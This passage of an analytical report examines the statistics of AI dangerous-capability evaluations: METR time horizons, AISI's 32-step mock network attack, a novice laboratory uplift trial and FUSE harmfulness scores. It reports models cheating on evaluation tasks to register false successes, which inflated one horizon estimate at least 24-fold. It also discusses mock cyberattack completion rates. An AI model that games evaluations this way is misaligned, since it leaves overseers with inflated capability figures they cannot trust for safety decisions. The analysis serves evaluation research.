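| Discard | The remaining runs are representative | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | The model could have solved the task honestly | over 270 hours | not reported |

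The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, while the sampling error in the lowest is about eightfold. A choice about scoring therefore affected the result more than chance did. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

Discarding the doubtful runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which determine the top of the curve. It also biases the estimate upward if a model cheats mainly when it cannot find an honest solution, because the discarded runs would then be mostly failures. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which gives a model no credit for a task it could have solved honestly. This is cautious for someone who wants a lower bound, but not for a safety decision, where the danger is in underestimating a model. The 11.3-hour figure is also not a strict lower bound, since any cheating that the reviewers missed still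 counts as success.

A few false passes can have a large effect on the estimated horizon because there are so few long tasks. If a model completes two of ten 16-hour tasks without cheating, its 20% success rate implies a horizon of about four hours, using the same slope as earlier. If it cheats on three more and passes them, its success rate rises to 50% and its estimated horizon to 16 hours.

Evaluators cannot apply a standard correction for cheating. When METR removed the cheating, its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about six, roughly a factor of two, while its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell by a factor of 24 or more. METR also says the amount of cheating it observes can depend on the prompts and the wording of the task instructions, so two careful laboratories could get different time horizons for the same model.

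Cheating can be evidence of hacking skill, as it was in the Hugging Face break-in, but evaluators would need to score it as a separate ability.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which gave reason to think that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon estimate contributed very little to it, and a trend is weakest as evidence when the worry is that a model has departed from that trend.

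### Longer tasks and less tidy ones

METR has since reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

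The evaluation-design result is an ordinary null result, so how much it rules out depends on how many designs METR's staff scored. Whether a design was "useful" was also their judgement, with no automatic check. The result does show that a long horizon on programming tasks does not carry over directly to work that requires judgement.

Figures from real work show a similar trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the midpoints of these ranges gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This calculation is rough because it uses only two points per month, and OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and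 the successes. Still, the October horizon is about a fifth of METR's strictest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the implied doubling time of about five months is close to the four months reported for METR's suite.

The two sources therefore roughly agree about the pace of improvement but not about the amount. Averages over real work also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs finished models. A horizon measures ability on a particular collection of tasks, so evaluators who want to apply it to a dangerous activity have to show that the activity resembles those tasks.

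### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in AISI's mock network attack, The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished it in six of ten.

Three completed attacks are more than enough to reject a claim of absence, if they were genuine, but they give only a very loose estimate of the success rate. The exact 95% interval is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 26% to 88% for six. Someone who made ten more attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success if the true rate were at the bottom of the first interval, and would be practically certain of one if it were at the top.

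The apparent doubling between versions could easily be chance. If both versions had the same success rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 37% of the time, given nine successes in 20 attempts overall (by Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two small samples). AISI would need roughly 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

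Step counts contain information that pass/fail results leave out. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance of completing each step and stops at its first failure.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 | Chance of no finish in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 71% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
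| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | 0.1% |

A test that counted only finished attacks would probably record ten failures for each model in the first two rows. Counting steps would show the second model completing more than twice as many on average, so evaluators could see it getting closer to a finished attack long before it completed one. This is the main attraction of counting steps for a developer who relies on an inability argument, because failing after four steps leaves a much larger safety margin than failing after 30.

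However, the average number of steps completed does not determine how often the model finishes, so evaluators need to know where each attempt stopped. If each step is equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, an average of 16 implies that the model finishes about 22% of the time. The average would also be 16 if every attempt stalled at the same obstacle after step 16, but the model would never finish. It would be 16 again if half of the attempts failed immediately and the other half completed every step, and the model would then finish half the time.

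If one obstacle causes most of the failures, the model has had little or no chance to try the later steps, so the score doesn't show whether it can do them. An attacker could help the model past the obstacle by hand, or buy a missing password. Starting some attempts after the obstacle, as Phuong and colleagues did with their self-proliferation task, would show whether the model can do the remaining steps.

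Steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 is not necessarily twice as capable as one that completes eight. The count can rank models on this network only until they regularly finish all the steps. Ten finishes in ten attempts would put the success rate above 69%, but would not show how the model would do on a harder network. CSIS makes the wider point that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises, and even if a model always completes a mock attack, evidence is still needed to link that result to an actual target.

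### A laboratory trial near the floor

Hong and colleagues tested uplift directly by randomly assigning novices to do laboratory work with or without AI. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, which taken literally means that AI made success slightly less likely. A standard approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.22 to 2.8, and even that is too narrow with only nine successes. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or nearly tripling it.

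The trial had little chance of detecting a moderately large effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of finding one, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect. The trial would also fail an equivalence test with the limit set at a doubling, since the interval reaches 2.8.

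A statistical model that the researchers fitted after the trial estimated an uplift of 1.4 times per task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This does not contradict the lower completion rate. A group can do better on individual tasks even when very few people in either group complete all of them, and the results on each task provide much more data than nine completed sequences. But the interval runs from about a quarter worse to more than 2.5 times better, so it includes no effect. Because the analysis was post hoc, it is more useful for suggesting what the next trial should test than for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed.

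Uplift per task also does not convert easily into uplift for a complete project, because small uncertainty about each task compounds into very large uncertainty about the whole. Suppose that a project has three stages, that the same factor applies independently at each, and that success rates are low enough to increase by that factor. A factor of 1.4 per stage then gives about 2.7 for the whole project, and the ends of the interval give 0.4 and 18.

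Hardly anyone finished the trial, which was its main weakness as a measurement. Righetti's proposed trial would run the same risk. Researchers can reduce it by recruiting people with more experience, so that more of them finish, but the trial would then measure uplift for a different group. Alternatively, they can keep the novices and decide beforehand to use progress through the stages as a main result, though this leaves open whether someone who gets further would eventually finish.

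The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result was already somewhat old when it appeared. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the time horizon on METR's software tasks rose from about three hours to about 12. That rise is a reason not to apply the trial's estimate to newer models, but it doesn't imply a fourfold increase in laboratory uplift, because models cannot check a cell culture the way they can run a program.

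Applying the estimate to other users is equally hard. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used AI models of DNA to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. The researchers were experts with specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening. The work had no comparison group, so it does not measure uplift, but it illustrates how little can be inferred from a trial with novices about a well-equipped laboratory.

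### Keeping unlike quantities apart

*FUSE*, published in September 2026, gives separate scores for knowledge, resistance to pressure from a questioner and harmfulness, rather than a single combined score. The harmfulness score consists of two numbers, one for how often the model withholds an answer and one for how usable its answers are when it gives them.

A combined score would hide the difference between two of its 12 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every harmful query, with an average severity of 69.6 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not answer 10.5% of the queries, but its answers to the rest had an average severity of 77.1. Multiplying the share answered by the average severity gives almost the same expected harm for both, 69.6 and 69.0. Someone who can reword an unanswered query and ask again would probably get more harmful answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

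Missing answers cause much the same problem in *FUSE* as cheating does for METR. Claude Opus 4.8 withheld 18% of its answers, but only 1% were refusals in words. The rest were empty replies, apparently from a filter outside the model. If empty replies count as safe, the model's expected harm is 63.9, below that of the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. If they would have been as severe as its other replies, it is 77.2, well above GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The lower figure describes the service as sold, and the higher one is closer to what someone might get with the filter off. The model's score for resisting pressure varies even more, falling from 99.6 to 23.7 if every conversation with only empty replies counts as zero.

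*FUSE* uses its severity scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. An AI model graded the answers, and on a sample of 50 its scores averaged 18.4 points higher than those of three human experts. For resistance to pressure, the gap was 23.8 points, ranging from about 17 on conversations the AI grader rated safe to about 40 on those it rated unsafe. Because the gap varies, subtracting a constant would not correct the scores.

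*FUSE*'s knowledge scale is much more precise, with standard errors of 0.09 to 0.16 units against a spread of 5.3 units in chemistry. The scale works because the questions cover a wide range of difficulty and no model is at the floor or ceiling overall. In cybersecurity, where *FUSE* ran only a small pilot, all three models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, scored above 98% on 75 public questions. A knowledge test on which such an old model gets nearly full marks gives no information about how well newer models hack.

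### How long a range lasts

| Measurement | Where it gave a usable amount | What ended the range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Software tasks from minutes to about 16 hours | Too few long tasks, and cheating |
| AISI's step count | Models that get partway through one network | Models that finish |
| AISI's completion rate | Models that sometimes finish | Only ten attempts, so wide intervals |
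| The trial by Hong and colleagues | None for the full sequence, and a rough estimate per task | Very few people finished in either group |
| *FUSE*'s knowledge scale | Chemistry and biology questions, relative to 12 models | Near-perfect scores in cybersecurity |

The measurements that worked best had many outcomes between complete failure and complete success. The width of the interval mattered less than one might expect. Among the main results, the per-task uplift estimate has the narrowest interval relative to its size, with an upper end 3.5 times the lower, compared with 6.5 times for Mythos Preview's horizon and about ten times for its completion rate. But the uplift interval includes 1, meaning no effect, so it doesn't establish even the direction of the effect. The wider intervals for Mythos Preview are entirely above zero, which is enough to show that the ability exists.

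Developers can extend a suite's range by adding harder tasks, at least when measuring level. If horizons double every four months, a suite that is reliable up to 128 hours instead of 16 would last about one more year. Timing three people as they each complete five 128-hour tasks would take 1,920 hours of skilled work, close to a full working year for one person.
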